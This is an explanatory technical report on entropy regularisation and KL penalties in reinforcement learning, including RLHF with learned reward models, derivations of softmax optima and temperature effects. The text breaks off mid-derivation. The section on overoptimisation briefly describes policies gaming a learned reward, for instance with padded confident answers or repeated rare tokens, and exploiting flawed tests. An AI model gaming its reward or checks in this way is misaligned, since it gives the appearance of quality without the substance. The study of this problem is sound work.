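# Entropy regularisation with a learned reward: how the temperature trades reward against exploration

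## The objective and its terms

Entropy regularisation is a technique in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It trains the program to maximise reward plus a term that grows with the randomness of the program's behaviour. A coefficient called the temperature sets how much reward a given amount of randomness is worth. The technique came into wide use in video games and simulated robotics, where a designer writes the reward as a rule. Developers of language models now also apply reinforcement learning to rewards from a neural network fitted to human judgements. Such a reward only estimates what people want, and training hard against it tends to amplify its errors. Randomness may keep the program away from those errors or lead it to them by chance.

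### Policy, return and entropy

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2016) describes the standard setting. At each time step, the learning program, or agent, receives a state s (a description of its situation) and selects an action a. The environment then supplies the next state and a numerical reward r. The policy π is the rule that connects states to actions; here it is a neural network that gives each action a probability π(a|s). The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards shrunk more by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s.

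If expected return is the only goal, randomness has no value in itself, and when one action is better than the rest, the best policy always takes it. But the agent has to learn which action is better, and if its policy becomes deterministic too early, it stops collecting evidence about the alternatives. Exploration means trying actions whose value is still unclear, which usually reduces reward in the short run.

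Entropy measures how random a policy is. For a policy that chooses among a finite set of actions,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the actions and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a coin with two heads has zero. With n equally likely options the entropy is log n, the largest value possible, so a language model that chooses among 100,000 word fragments (tokens) can reach at most 11.5 nats per choice.

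A robot's motor commands can take any value in a range, so entropy is calculated from probability densities instead of probabilities and can be negative. A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a uniform distribution over an interval of width one half has −0.69. The entropy term, which is meant to encourage randomness, can therefore subtract from the objective.

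### The maximum-entropy objective

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, state the objective in the form that most later work uses. The best policy maximises

Σ E( r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)) ),

a sum over time steps, where E denotes the average over the states and actions that the policy itself produces. The temperature α has the units of reward per nat. It is an exchange rate: at α = 1, a policy may give up as much as one unit of reward for one more nat of entropy and be no worse off.

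A single choice between two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, makes the exchange concrete.

| Probability of the better action | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.19 | 1.89 |

Of these three policies, the deterministic policy scores highest at the low temperature, the 90/10 policy at the middle one and the 50/50 policy at the high one. As the temperature α approaches zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one. Practitioners either fix α by hand or let an algorithm adjust it during training.

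Haarnoja and colleagues give two reasons for adding the entropy term. It encourages the policy to explore widely while still abandoning clearly unpromising actions, and it spreads probability evenly over actions that look equally good, whereas a policy trained without it might settle on one of them by accident.

The sum over time steps matters as much as the entropy term itself. Haarnoja and colleagues define a "soft" state value,

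V(s) = E( Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ),

and then build the value of each action from the reward it earns plus the discounted soft value of the state that follows. Since the average of −log π is the entropy, every future state contributes its entropy to the value of the present action. An action that leads to a place where the policy is still undecided gains value for that reason alone.

### Entropy bonus and entropy in the return

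Many algorithms labelled "entropy-regularised" only add the policy's entropy at the current step to the training loss and leave the return unchanged. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call this the "naive" version and the full objective the "proper" one. In their analogy with mental effort, the one-step bonus accounts for the effort an action requires now but ignores the effort it will cause later. In this terminology, "entropy bonus" means only the one-step term.

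Adding entropy to the objective can discourage an agent from finishing its task. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows this with a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and receives a reward of −0.05 at every step until it reaches the right end, where the episode ends. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of 0.8 and above move it to the right. An untrained policy that picks uniformly has an entropy of about 0.69 nats. At a temperature of α = 0.2, that entropy adds roughly 0.14 per step, for a net gain of 0.09. Since the agent gains nothing after the episode ends, the best policy under the combined objective is to avoid the right end.

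The training runs confirmed this. With α fixed at 0.2, the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues made hardly any progress. The agent learned the task when Yu and colleagues removed entropy from the value of future steps and kept the one-step term, and also when they kept the future entropy but subtracted its running average. With an adjustable α, the agent eventually learned the task too, but more slowly. In a variant of the chain with no terminal state, all three methods reached the optimum, which shows that the problem arises because entropy accrues only while an episode lasts and so shifts the balance between continuing and stopping.

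The one-step bonus is not always the safer choice. Schulman and colleagues compared the two versions on Atari games at α = 0.01, with settings tuned for the naive version, and the proper version did as well as the naive one, or possibly better. Games differ in how much an agent gains by prolonging them, and α was small.

### Origins

The two versions have separate histories. Williams and Peng (1991) added an entropy term to expected reward in *Function Optimization Using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. According to *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016), they did this to promote exploration, because direct maximisation of reward easily gets stuck in a local optimum. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used the maximum-entropy framework for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, and Ziebart's 2010 thesis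 is the usual reference for the full objective. Mnih and colleagues brought the one-step bonus into deep reinforcement learning in 2016, crediting Williams and Peng and reporting that it discouraged premature convergence on poor deterministic policies. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms that included entropy in the return followed over the next two years.

### Rewards learned from human comparisons

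All of this takes the reward as given, but nobody can write down the reward for a request such as "summarise this article", so developers of language models estimate it from human judgements. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual pipeline, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model first learns to predict text from a large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of prompts with good responses, which produces the supervised model. Next they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which response they prefer, and fit a reward model to the answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the supervised model so that its responses score highly on the reward model.

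The reward model is typically a small network on top of a pretrained language model. It takes a prompt x and a response y and produces a single number r(x, y). People supply comparisons, however, and not numbers, so the fit needs an assumption that links the two. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards imply an even split between raters. A difference of 1 implies that 73 per cent prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 implies 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over the pairs, where y₁ is the response the rater preferred.

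The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The comparisons therefore leave the zero point undetermined, but they do fix the scale, since one unit of reward is one unit of log-odds. The model also assumes that a single number can rank all responses to a prompt. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards fits their preferences, and a lasting disagreement between groups of raters looks the same as noise. Murphy points to alternatives based on social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences.

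A reward model is thus a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the model fits the raters imperfectly, and that the raters, who stand in for users, work in a controlled setting and may have different wishes. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy keeps rising while true quality falls. It typically follows a period in which both improve, so it is hard to notice from the training reward alone. Lambert's examples include long, confident responses that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

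Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, judged by the same measure. An overoptimised policy may score well on new prompts too, but the measure itself is flawed. Bai and colleagues (2022) tested for this in an experiment that Lambert reproduces. They split a set of human preferences in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This test probably understates the problem, because both reward models learned from the same kind of data and the test can't reveal errors they share.

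Lambert considers overoptimisation unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. For mathematics and programming, developers can often remove this source of error by replacing the reward model with a check of the final answer or a set of test cases. A policy can still exploit a flawed test.

### The KL penalty

The standard defence is to keep the policy close to a reference policy, normally the supervised model from which reinforcement learning starts. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

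D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability where π_ref has little. The divergence of a 90/10 coin from a fair coin is 0.37 nats. In the opposite direction it is 0.51, so the order of the two policies matters. The last stage of the pipeline then maximises

E( r(x, y) ) − β D(π ‖ π_ref),

in which the weight β sets the charge for moving away from the reference.

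The KL penalty and the entropy term are closely related. If the reference policy is uniform over n options, the KL divergence equals log n − H(π), and Schulman and colleagues use this identity to treat the entropy term as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, up to a constant. With any other reference, the KL penalty splits into a reward of β per nat of entropy and a penalty on responses to which the reference policy gives low probability. An RLHF run with a KL penalty therefore already contains an entropy term, even when its developers set α to zero. In practice, the second part distinguishes the KL penalty from the entropy term, because it pulls a language model towards the ordinary text that the reference policy produces. The entropy term alone pulls the model towards the uniform policy, which generates random tokens.

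Even the constant log n can affect the results. Schulman and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with entropy in the return, written either as an entropy term or as a KL penalty against the uniform policy. At α = 0.1, the entropy version seemed slightly better than the standard algorithm and the KL version seemed worse. They explain this by the effect seen in the five-position chain, where a positive constant at every step favours longer episodes. They ran each variant only twice per game, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a longer episode does add the constant to the return more times.

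### Text as one choice or as many

A language model writes one token at a time, which can be described as a decision problem in two ways. In the first, the prompt is the state, the complete response is a single action, and the episode ends after that action. In the second, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. Murphy shows that the expected reward is the same in both descriptions, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

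Entropy also carries over to a whole response, where it is the expected sum of the entropies of the token choices. A response of 200 tokens, each as uncertain as the 90/10 coin, has 65 nats of entropy. At α = 0.01 this adds 0.65 to the objective, as much as the reward gap between two responses when raters prefer the better one about two times in three. A response of 400 such tokens adds twice as much, while the reward model still gives a single score. Averaging entropy over tokens removes this incentive to write longer responses, but it also changes the objective.

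Whether the entropy bonus and the maximum-entropy objective differ also depends on whether the response is treated as one choice or as a sequence of tokens. If it is one choice, there are no future steps and the two are the same. If it is a sequence, a stock opening phrase may leave only one likely continuation while another opening leaves many. The maximum-entropy objective credits the first token of the more open-ended reply with the entropy that follows, but a per-token bonus does not.

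### Temperature, sampling temperature and the scale of the reward

In language modelling, "temperature" can also mean the sampling temperature T, a setting for generating text. The sampler raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 2 a 90/10 choice becomes 75/25, and at T = 0.5 it becomes roughly 99/1. This leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas the training temperature α influences which weights training produces. Because training uses the return, the effect of α on a choice can depend on where that choice leads. Sampling temperature flattens or sharpens each choice regardless of its consequences, so raising T after training does not in general reproduce a policy trained at a higher α. A reinforcement learning run can involve both temperatures, because it has to sample responses in order to score them.

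The symbol for the entropy weight also varies between sources. This report uses α, but Mnih and colleagues write β, which elsewhere denotes the weight on the KL penalty. Schulman and colleagues write τ, and Murphy in places writes η.

Rescaling the reward shifts the balance between reward and entropy, just as changing α does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. With an entropy term, it has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by ten. Schulman and colleagues note that one could therefore eliminate the temperature by rescaling the rewards, and Haarnoja and colleagues give this dependence as the reason why a temperature that suits one task can badly degrade performance on another. When developers refit or normalise a learned reward model, any change in the spread of its scores alters the effective temperature, even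 if α stays the same.

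## Theory of the optimum: what each temperature makes the best policy do

For a single choice among a finite number of responses, the maximum-entropy objective has an exact solution. It assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses and that training finds the true optimum. A real network does not fully meet either condition, so the solution describes the point that training moves the policy towards, and a run may stop well short of it.

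### From the objective to exp(r/α)

Suppose a prompt has n possible responses with rewards r₁ to rₙ, and the policy gives them probabilities π₁ to πₙ. The objective is

Σ πᵢ rᵢ − α Σ πᵢ log πᵢ,

where the probabilities must sum to one. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add λ(Σ πᵢ − 1) to the objective, with λ an unknown constant, and to set the derivative with respect to each πᵢ to zero:

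rᵢ − α(log πᵢ + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives log πᵢ = rᵢ/α + c, where c = λ/α − 1 is the same for every response. Exponentiating, and choosing c so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

πᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(rⱼ/α).

This function is called the softmax. The objective is strictly concave (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*), so the solution is the only maximum.

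A second route to the same answer also shows what every other policy loses. Write π* for the softmax policy. Its formula implies rᵢ = α log πᵢ* + α log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns the score of any policy π into

α log Z − α D(π ‖ π*).

The best achievable score is therefore α log Z, and any other policy falls short by α times its divergence from the softmax.

Three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0 show the effect of the temperature.

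| Temperature α | Probabilities (%) | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Objective, α log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 87 / 12 / 2 | 1.85 | 0.44 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 67 / 24 / 9 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 40 / 33 / 27 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 6.56 |

As the policy flattens, each additional nat of entropy requires giving up more expected reward. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 lowers expected reward by 0.28 and adds 0.39 nats of entropy, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers expected reward by 0.44 and adds only 0.25 nats, because the maximum entropy for three options is 1.10 nats. The odds between two responses are exp((r₁ − r₂)/α), so one unit of reward multiplies the odds by 7.4 at α = 0.5, by 2.7 at α = 1 and by 1.2 at α = 5. In a single choice, every positive temperature preserves the ranking of the responses and leaves bad responses with a nonzero probability.

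### Only the ratio of reward to temperature matters

Rescaling the reward acts like a change of temperature because the rewards enter the formula only as r/α. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 at α = 1 gives the weights e⁴, e² and 1, the same as the original rewards give at α = 0.5, so the policy is again 87/12/2. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies each weight and Z by exp(c/α), so the factors cancel and the policy stays the same.

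This limits what anyone can learn about a reward by watching behaviour. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator follows a softmax policy, and finds the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) writes the reversed formula as r = α log π + α log Z. An observer who sees the 87/12/2 policy can therefore calculate that the first response's reward is 4α higher than the third's. But the observer can't determine α from the data, so small reward differences at a low temperature look the same as large differences at a high one.

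Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) faced this ambiguity in *TRAIL-IRL*, which fits a mixture of rewards and temperatures to 140 autumn migration tracks from 79 white storks. They wanted to separate birds that pursue different goals from birds that pursue the same goal less consistently. To make the temperatures estimable, they set the reward scale by convention, requiring the rewards to average zero over the actions in each state and the reward function as a whole to have size one. The data best supported four reward classes and three temperature levels. The temperatures are comparable between birds, but their absolute values depend on the convention.

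A demonstrator can show softmax behaviour without valuing randomness. Economists have long used a model in which people always choose the best option, but each option's value includes a private random shock from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. The resulting choice probabilities also follow a softmax, with the scale of the shocks in place of α. Kang proves that this model and the maximum-entropy model, both at unit scale, produce the same policy over any number of steps, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

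The Bradley–Terry model is a softmax over two responses with the temperature set to 1. If raters choose at some other temperature, the fitted rewards are their true rewards divided by that temperature. Careless raters therefore produce a reward model with a narrower spread, just as raters with weaker preferences would. In effect, developers measure α during training in units of the raters' inconsistency.

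### When α = 1 reproduces the raters' preferences

A policy trained at α = 1 on a perfectly fitted reward should therefore produce responses as varied as the raters' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rewards of 2 and 1 mean that 73 per cent of raters prefer the first response to the second. The policy in the table generates these responses 67 and 24 per cent of the time, which is also a ratio of 73 to 27.

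Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that entropy with weight 1 is essentially the only term with this property. Their starting point is a prompt for which 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. Pure reward maximisation always gives the first answer. They ask which function R, added to the reward and depending only on the response's own probability, would make the best policy proportional to exp(r). The objective becomes Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), and the derivative condition is

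rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ R′(πᵢ) + λ = 0.

If the solution is to match the preferences, then rᵢ must equal log πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this leaves an equation in R alone:

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Averaging over the policy leaves C₁ unchanged and turns C₂/π into C₂ times the number of responses. Neither result depends on the policy, so neither affects the optimum. The remaining term is the average of −log π, which is the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1. The theorem holds in both directions, since this term yields matching and no other function of the probability does.

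Other temperatures distort the preferences. Since exp(r) is proportional to the share of raters who prefer a response, the optimum at temperature α raises those shares to the power 1/α and renormalises them. An 80/20 split becomes 94/6 at α = 0.5 and 67/33 at α = 2.

Whether matching is desirable depends on why raters disagree. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. For example, a restaurant chain that asks whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, add cases with less at stake for society. If raters have no preference between two synonyms, a policy that always picks one of them loses variety for no gain. If 60 per cent of the preferred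 solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40 per cent use another, a policy that always uses the majority technique will fail repeatedly on a problem that needs the other.

Matching the raters does harm when their disagreement is error. If 80 per cent of raters recognise the right answer to a factual question, a policy that matches them gives the wrong answer one time in five. A lower temperature then works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues report a 37 per cent disagreement rate between raters in the preference data they used, and cite evidence that much of it is random noise. However, a single α applies to every prompt, and it's impossible to tell from comparisons alone which disagreements are noise and which are differences of opinion. The theorem also takes the reward model as given, so a policy that matches a wrong reward reproduces its errors in proportion.

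### What the KL penalty changes

Replacing the entropy term with a KL penalty changes one line of the derivation. The derivative condition becomes

rᵢ − β( log(πᵢ/π_ref,ᵢ) + 1 ) + λ = 0,

and the solution is πᵢ proportional to π_ref,ᵢ exp(rᵢ/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) made this formula widely known by using it to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the base policy "exponentially tilted" by the reward: the reference supplies the starting probabilities and the reward multiplies them.

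Suppose the reference policy gives the responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0 probabilities of 1, 9 and 90 per cent. At β = 1 their weights are 0.01 × e², 0.09 × e and 0.90, so the best policy gives them probabilities of about 6, 20 and 74 per cent. Expected reward rises from 0.11 under the reference to 0.32, far below the 1.58 that the best policy reaches with an entropy term at the same β. The rewards imply that 88 per cent of raters prefer the first response to the third, but when the policy produces one of those two, it produces the first only 8 per cent of the time.

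Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it persists even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The KL optimum matches preferences only if β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, and no useful language model is uniform. The discrepancy can be severe. For randomly generated pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model's relative probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Differences in length may explain the clustering, since a response's probability shrinks with every added token.

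Reducing β weakens the reference policy's influence and sharpens the preferences. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If two responses are equally likely under the reference, an 80/20 preference becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001 at β = 0.1. So a policy that nearly always gives the same answer may be the correct solution to its objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that the reward, the reference policy, and the type and weight of the penalty together define a target distribution, which is itself concentrated at common settings.

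### Entropy and KL penalty together

Many training runs use both terms. Since the KL penalty already contains β H(π), the two entropy terms add up, and the rest of the penalty, β Σ πᵢ log π_ref,ᵢ, has the form of an expected reward. The whole objective is then

Σ πᵢ( rᵢ + β log π_ref,ᵢ ) + (α + β) H(π).

This is the original problem with a modified reward and a temperature of α + β, so the solution needs no new derivation:

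πᵢ proportional to exp( (rᵢ + β log π_ref,ᵢ) / (α + β) ).

Slocum and colleagues derive the same optimum but use a single letter for the total weight on entropy, which is α + β here. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat β log π_ref as an implicit reward. If the reference policy is the optimum of some earlier reward at temperature β, then training with a KL penalty optimises the sum of the earlier reward and the new one. In the example, the implicit reward is log 90, or 4.5 units, higher for the third response than for the first. The learned reward is 2 units higher for the first, so the third still has the higher total. They note that real reference policies need not be optimal for any reward, in which case the implicit reward can't be interpreted as an earlier training objective.

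Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, interpret this kind of solution as an opinion pool that combines the reference policy with the distribution proportional to exp(r), which matches the raters. The pool raises each distribution to a power and multiplies the results. In the notation used here, the powers are β/(α + β) for the reference and 1/(α + β) for the raters. They sum to one exactly when α = 1, and the best policy is then a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. When α < 1, the powers sum to more than one, and the pool is sharper than a mean.

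| α | β | Probabilities (%) | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 67 / 24 / 9 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 / 20 / 74 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 / 29 / 55 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 / 33 / 38 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

Adding entropy to the KL-penalised objective raises expected reward here from 0.32 to 0.61, because it reduces the influence of a reference policy that favours the worst response. The same change would lower expected reward if the reference policy were better, or if β were already small enough for the reward to dominate.

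The joint optimum equals the KL optimum raised to the power β/(α + β) and rescaled to sum to one. Slocum and colleagues compare this to applying a sampling temperature to whole responses. This transformation preserves the ranking of complete responses, which token-by-token sampling temperature does not guarantee.

### The counting problem

A language model chooses among every string it could write, and the softmax gives each string its own weight. Suppose that 80 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that A has one wording while B has ten equally good ones. At α = 1 the weights are 4 for A and 1 for each version of B, so the policy gives answer A only 4 times in 14, even though it matches the raters' 4-to-1 preference between A and any single wording of B.

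Gibberish has far more versions than any opinion. Xiao and colleagues give the vocabulary of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, as 50,272 tokens. The logarithm of that number is 10.8, so ten tokens allow about e^108 strings, or 10^47. Suppose one string is good and all the others share the same lower reward. If the good string leads by Δ, its weight relative to each of the others is exp(Δ/α), and it holds half the probability only when exp(Δ/α) equals the number of the others. It therefore needs a lead of

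Δ ≈ 108α.

No realistic reward model gives such a lead at α = 1. If 999 raters in 1,000 prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry reward difference is 6.9. This difference is enough for ten tokens only if α is below about 0.064, and for 200 tokens only if α is below 0.0032.

Most prompts have many good answers, but this lowers the required lead only modestly. If ten tokens are acceptable at each of the ten positions, there are 10^10 good strings, and the lead falls from 108α to 85α. In general, the required lead is α log(N/G), where N is the number of strings and G is the number of good ones.

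Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, arrives at the same quantity in a bound on how much reward an entropy-regularised policy can lose. One part of the bound comes from incomplete optimisation and can shrink as α rises, which is the benefit of entropy. The other part is the bias α log(N/G), which grows with response length, vocabulary size and the rarity of good responses. Shen illustrated the trade-off with an artificial task of 100,000 actions, where entropy regularisation helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but brought no gain when five or fewer were.

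Even a small excess probability of choosing a bad token at each step adds up over a long sequence. *TRE* (2026) notes that only a few of the roughly 150,000 tokens in a vocabulary continue a text sensibly at any point, and argues that one bad token can invalidate the rest of a chain of reasoning. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing such a token, a sequence of 32 steps avoids them all 97 per cent of the time, and one of 512 steps only 60 per cent. In *TRE*'s experiments, a temperature of 0.0001 brought gains at a horizon of 32 and none at 512. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows an extreme case, in which training with a plain entropy term made the distribution of the first token nearly uniform over the vocabulary.

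A KL penalty on its own avoids the counting problem. Its optimum weights each string by its reference probability, so a trillion meaningless strings with a combined reference probability of one in a million still count for one in a million before the reward acts. When both terms are present, part of the problem returns. Suppose N meaningless strings with equal rewards share a reference probability m evenly, which is the worst case, and a good response has reference probability p. Setting the weight of the good response equal to the combined weight of the others gives the lead it needs:

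Δ = α log N + β log(m/p).

The KL penalty thus leaves the disadvantage of α log N in place but adds a term that offsets it. For ten tokens, with α = 0.01, β = 0.1, p = 1 per cent and m = 0.01 per cent, the disadvantage is 1.08 and the offset is 0.46, so the good response needs a lead of 0.62. Cutting α to 0.001 reduces the disadvantage to 0.11, which is less than the offset, so the good response needs no lead.

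Xiao and colleagues' first attempt at preference matching produced unnatural text, so they divided the responses into two groups. Responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold receive the entropy term, and all others receive a KL penalty with weight 1. Within the first group, the best policy is still exactly proportional to exp(r). In the second, each response's weight includes its tiny reference probability, so the large number of such responses no longer matters. However, the threshold also excludes unusual but good answers from exact matching.

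### Why longer text earns more entropy

The same count explains why entropy regularisation favours long strings. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by the size of the vocabulary. If all strings up to some maximum length had equal rewards, the best policy at any positive temperature would be uniform over them, and 99.998 per cent of those strings have the maximum length.

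Restricting the model to sensible text weakens this effect but does not remove it. Suppose that every position allows three equally good continuations. An answer with 20 extra tokens then has 3^20 times as many versions, about 3.5 billion, which adds 22 nats of entropy. At α = 0.05 those nats are worth 1.1 units of reward, so the policy would write long and short answers equally often even if 75 per cent of raters preferred the short ones. A KL penalty counteracts this effect because each extra token also has to be probable under the reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün note that the entropy term alone does not constrain length in this way, and they divide it by the length of the response.

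Dividing the entropy bonus by response length caps the gain from gibberish at α times the maximum entropy of a single token, or 10.8α for the OPT vocabulary, however long the text. But the optimum is no longer proportional to exp(r/α). Repeating the derivation with α/L in place of α shows that the optimal policy chooses between two responses of the same length L as if the temperature were α/L. For two 100-token responses, a coefficient of 1 acts like a temperature of 0.01, so coefficients from length-normalised runs are not comparable with those from runs that sum entropy over tokens.

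### Several steps: the soft Bellman equation

When a choice affects later choices, the one-step solution applies at every state, with the long-run value Q(s, a) in place of the reward. The best attainable score in the one-step problem was α log Z, so the best soft value of a state is

V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a)/α ), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E( V(s′) ),

where the sum runs over the actions and s′ is the state that follows. Together these form the soft Bellman equation, and the best policy is π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α ).

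Each value depends on later values, so an algorithm starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly. Kang shows that this works because, if every Q is off by at most d, then V = α log Σ exp(Q/α) is also off by at most d. Discounting then reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size in each round, so the process converges to a unique solution. V also lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus α log n, where n is the number of actions. As α approaches zero, the equation therefore becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, which takes the maximum.

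Haarnoja and colleagues turn this into a training method that alternates between estimating Q for the current policy and moving the policy towards exp(Q/α). They prove that no round makes the policy worse when the set of actions is finite. For continuous actions, a network usually can't represent exp(Q/α) exactly, so they choose the policy it can represent that is closest in KL divergence.

Over several steps, the temperature can change which action is most likely, which it can't do in a single choice. Suppose one action earns 2.2 and ends the episode, while another earns nothing but leads to a second stage with three options, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, without discounting. The last column of the first table gives the soft value of the second stage. At α = 0.5 it is 2.07, and the policy stops 56 per cent of the time. At α = 1 it is 2.41, and the policy stops 45 per cent of the time. At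 α = 5 the policy stops only 29 per cent of the time. The agent continues more often at higher temperatures because the second stage has three options, although none earns as much as stopping. With an entropy bonus, the value of the second stage would be its expected reward alone, 1.58 at α = 1, and the policy would stop 65 per cent of the time.

When each action has only one possible outcome and rewards are not discounted, as in text generation, these step-by-step choices give each complete path a probability proportional to exp(total reward/α). The token-level and whole-response problems therefore have the same optimum, and the counting and length arguments apply to both.

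Longer horizons also make it harder to infer rewards from behaviour. Take any function F of the state and add F(s) − γ E(F(s′)) to the reward. This raises Q by F(s) for every action in state s, so the softmax doesn't change. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the rewards compatible with an observed policy are exactly those of the form

α log π(a|s) + F(s) − γ E( F(s′) ).

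The temperature multiplies the only part of the reward that the data determine. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, where the reward also remains unknown for behaviour that the policy almost never produces. More data from the same setting can't determine the rest of the reward, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, if the temperature is known, observing behaviour that pursues the same reward under a suitably different discount rate or dynamics determines the reward up to a constant.

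That constant leaves the best policy unchanged only if every episode has the same length. In a task that the agent can end, F must be zero after the end, so a constant reward per step no longer has the form F(s) − γ E(F(s′)). It changes the best policy, as the per-step entropy bonus did in the five-position chain of Yu and colleagues.

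## How the temperature is set and adapted during training

Only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, so a fixed α gives the intended degree of randomness for just one size of reward. A developer who fixes α therefore has to search for a new value on each task.

The right value of α also changes during a run. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the size of the reward depends on the policy as well as the task. A simulated robot that always falls over earns little whatever it does, whereas a competent one can lose a lot of reward from a single bad step. As the policy improves, the differences between action values can grow, so an α that allowed plenty of exploration at the start may allow hardly any later.

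Language models raise the same difficulty. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) observes that too small an entropy coefficient fails to prevent entropy collapse, a fall of entropy to near zero, while too large a coefficient makes the output excessively random. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on training models for mathematics and programming, describes the entropy term as highly sensitive to both the coefficient and the training data. In an ablation by Shen that used a constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply in the middle of training, and the responses filled with repeated reasoning that did not raise the scores.

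Haarnoja and colleagues fix only the policy's average entropy and let α vary to maintain it. They reject fixing the entropy in every state, for instance by adding the same amount of noise to every action, because a policy should be more random where the best action is unclear than where it is obvious.

### Entropy as a constraint

Haarnoja and colleagues replace the maximum-entropy objective with a constrained one. The policy should maximise

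E( Σ r(s, a) ), subject to E( −log π(a|s) ) ≥ H₀ at every time step,

where H₀ is the target entropy and the averages run over the states that the policy visits. The temperature no longer appears. It returns as a Lagrange multiplier, a price on violating the constraint.

A single choice among n responses shows how. Write

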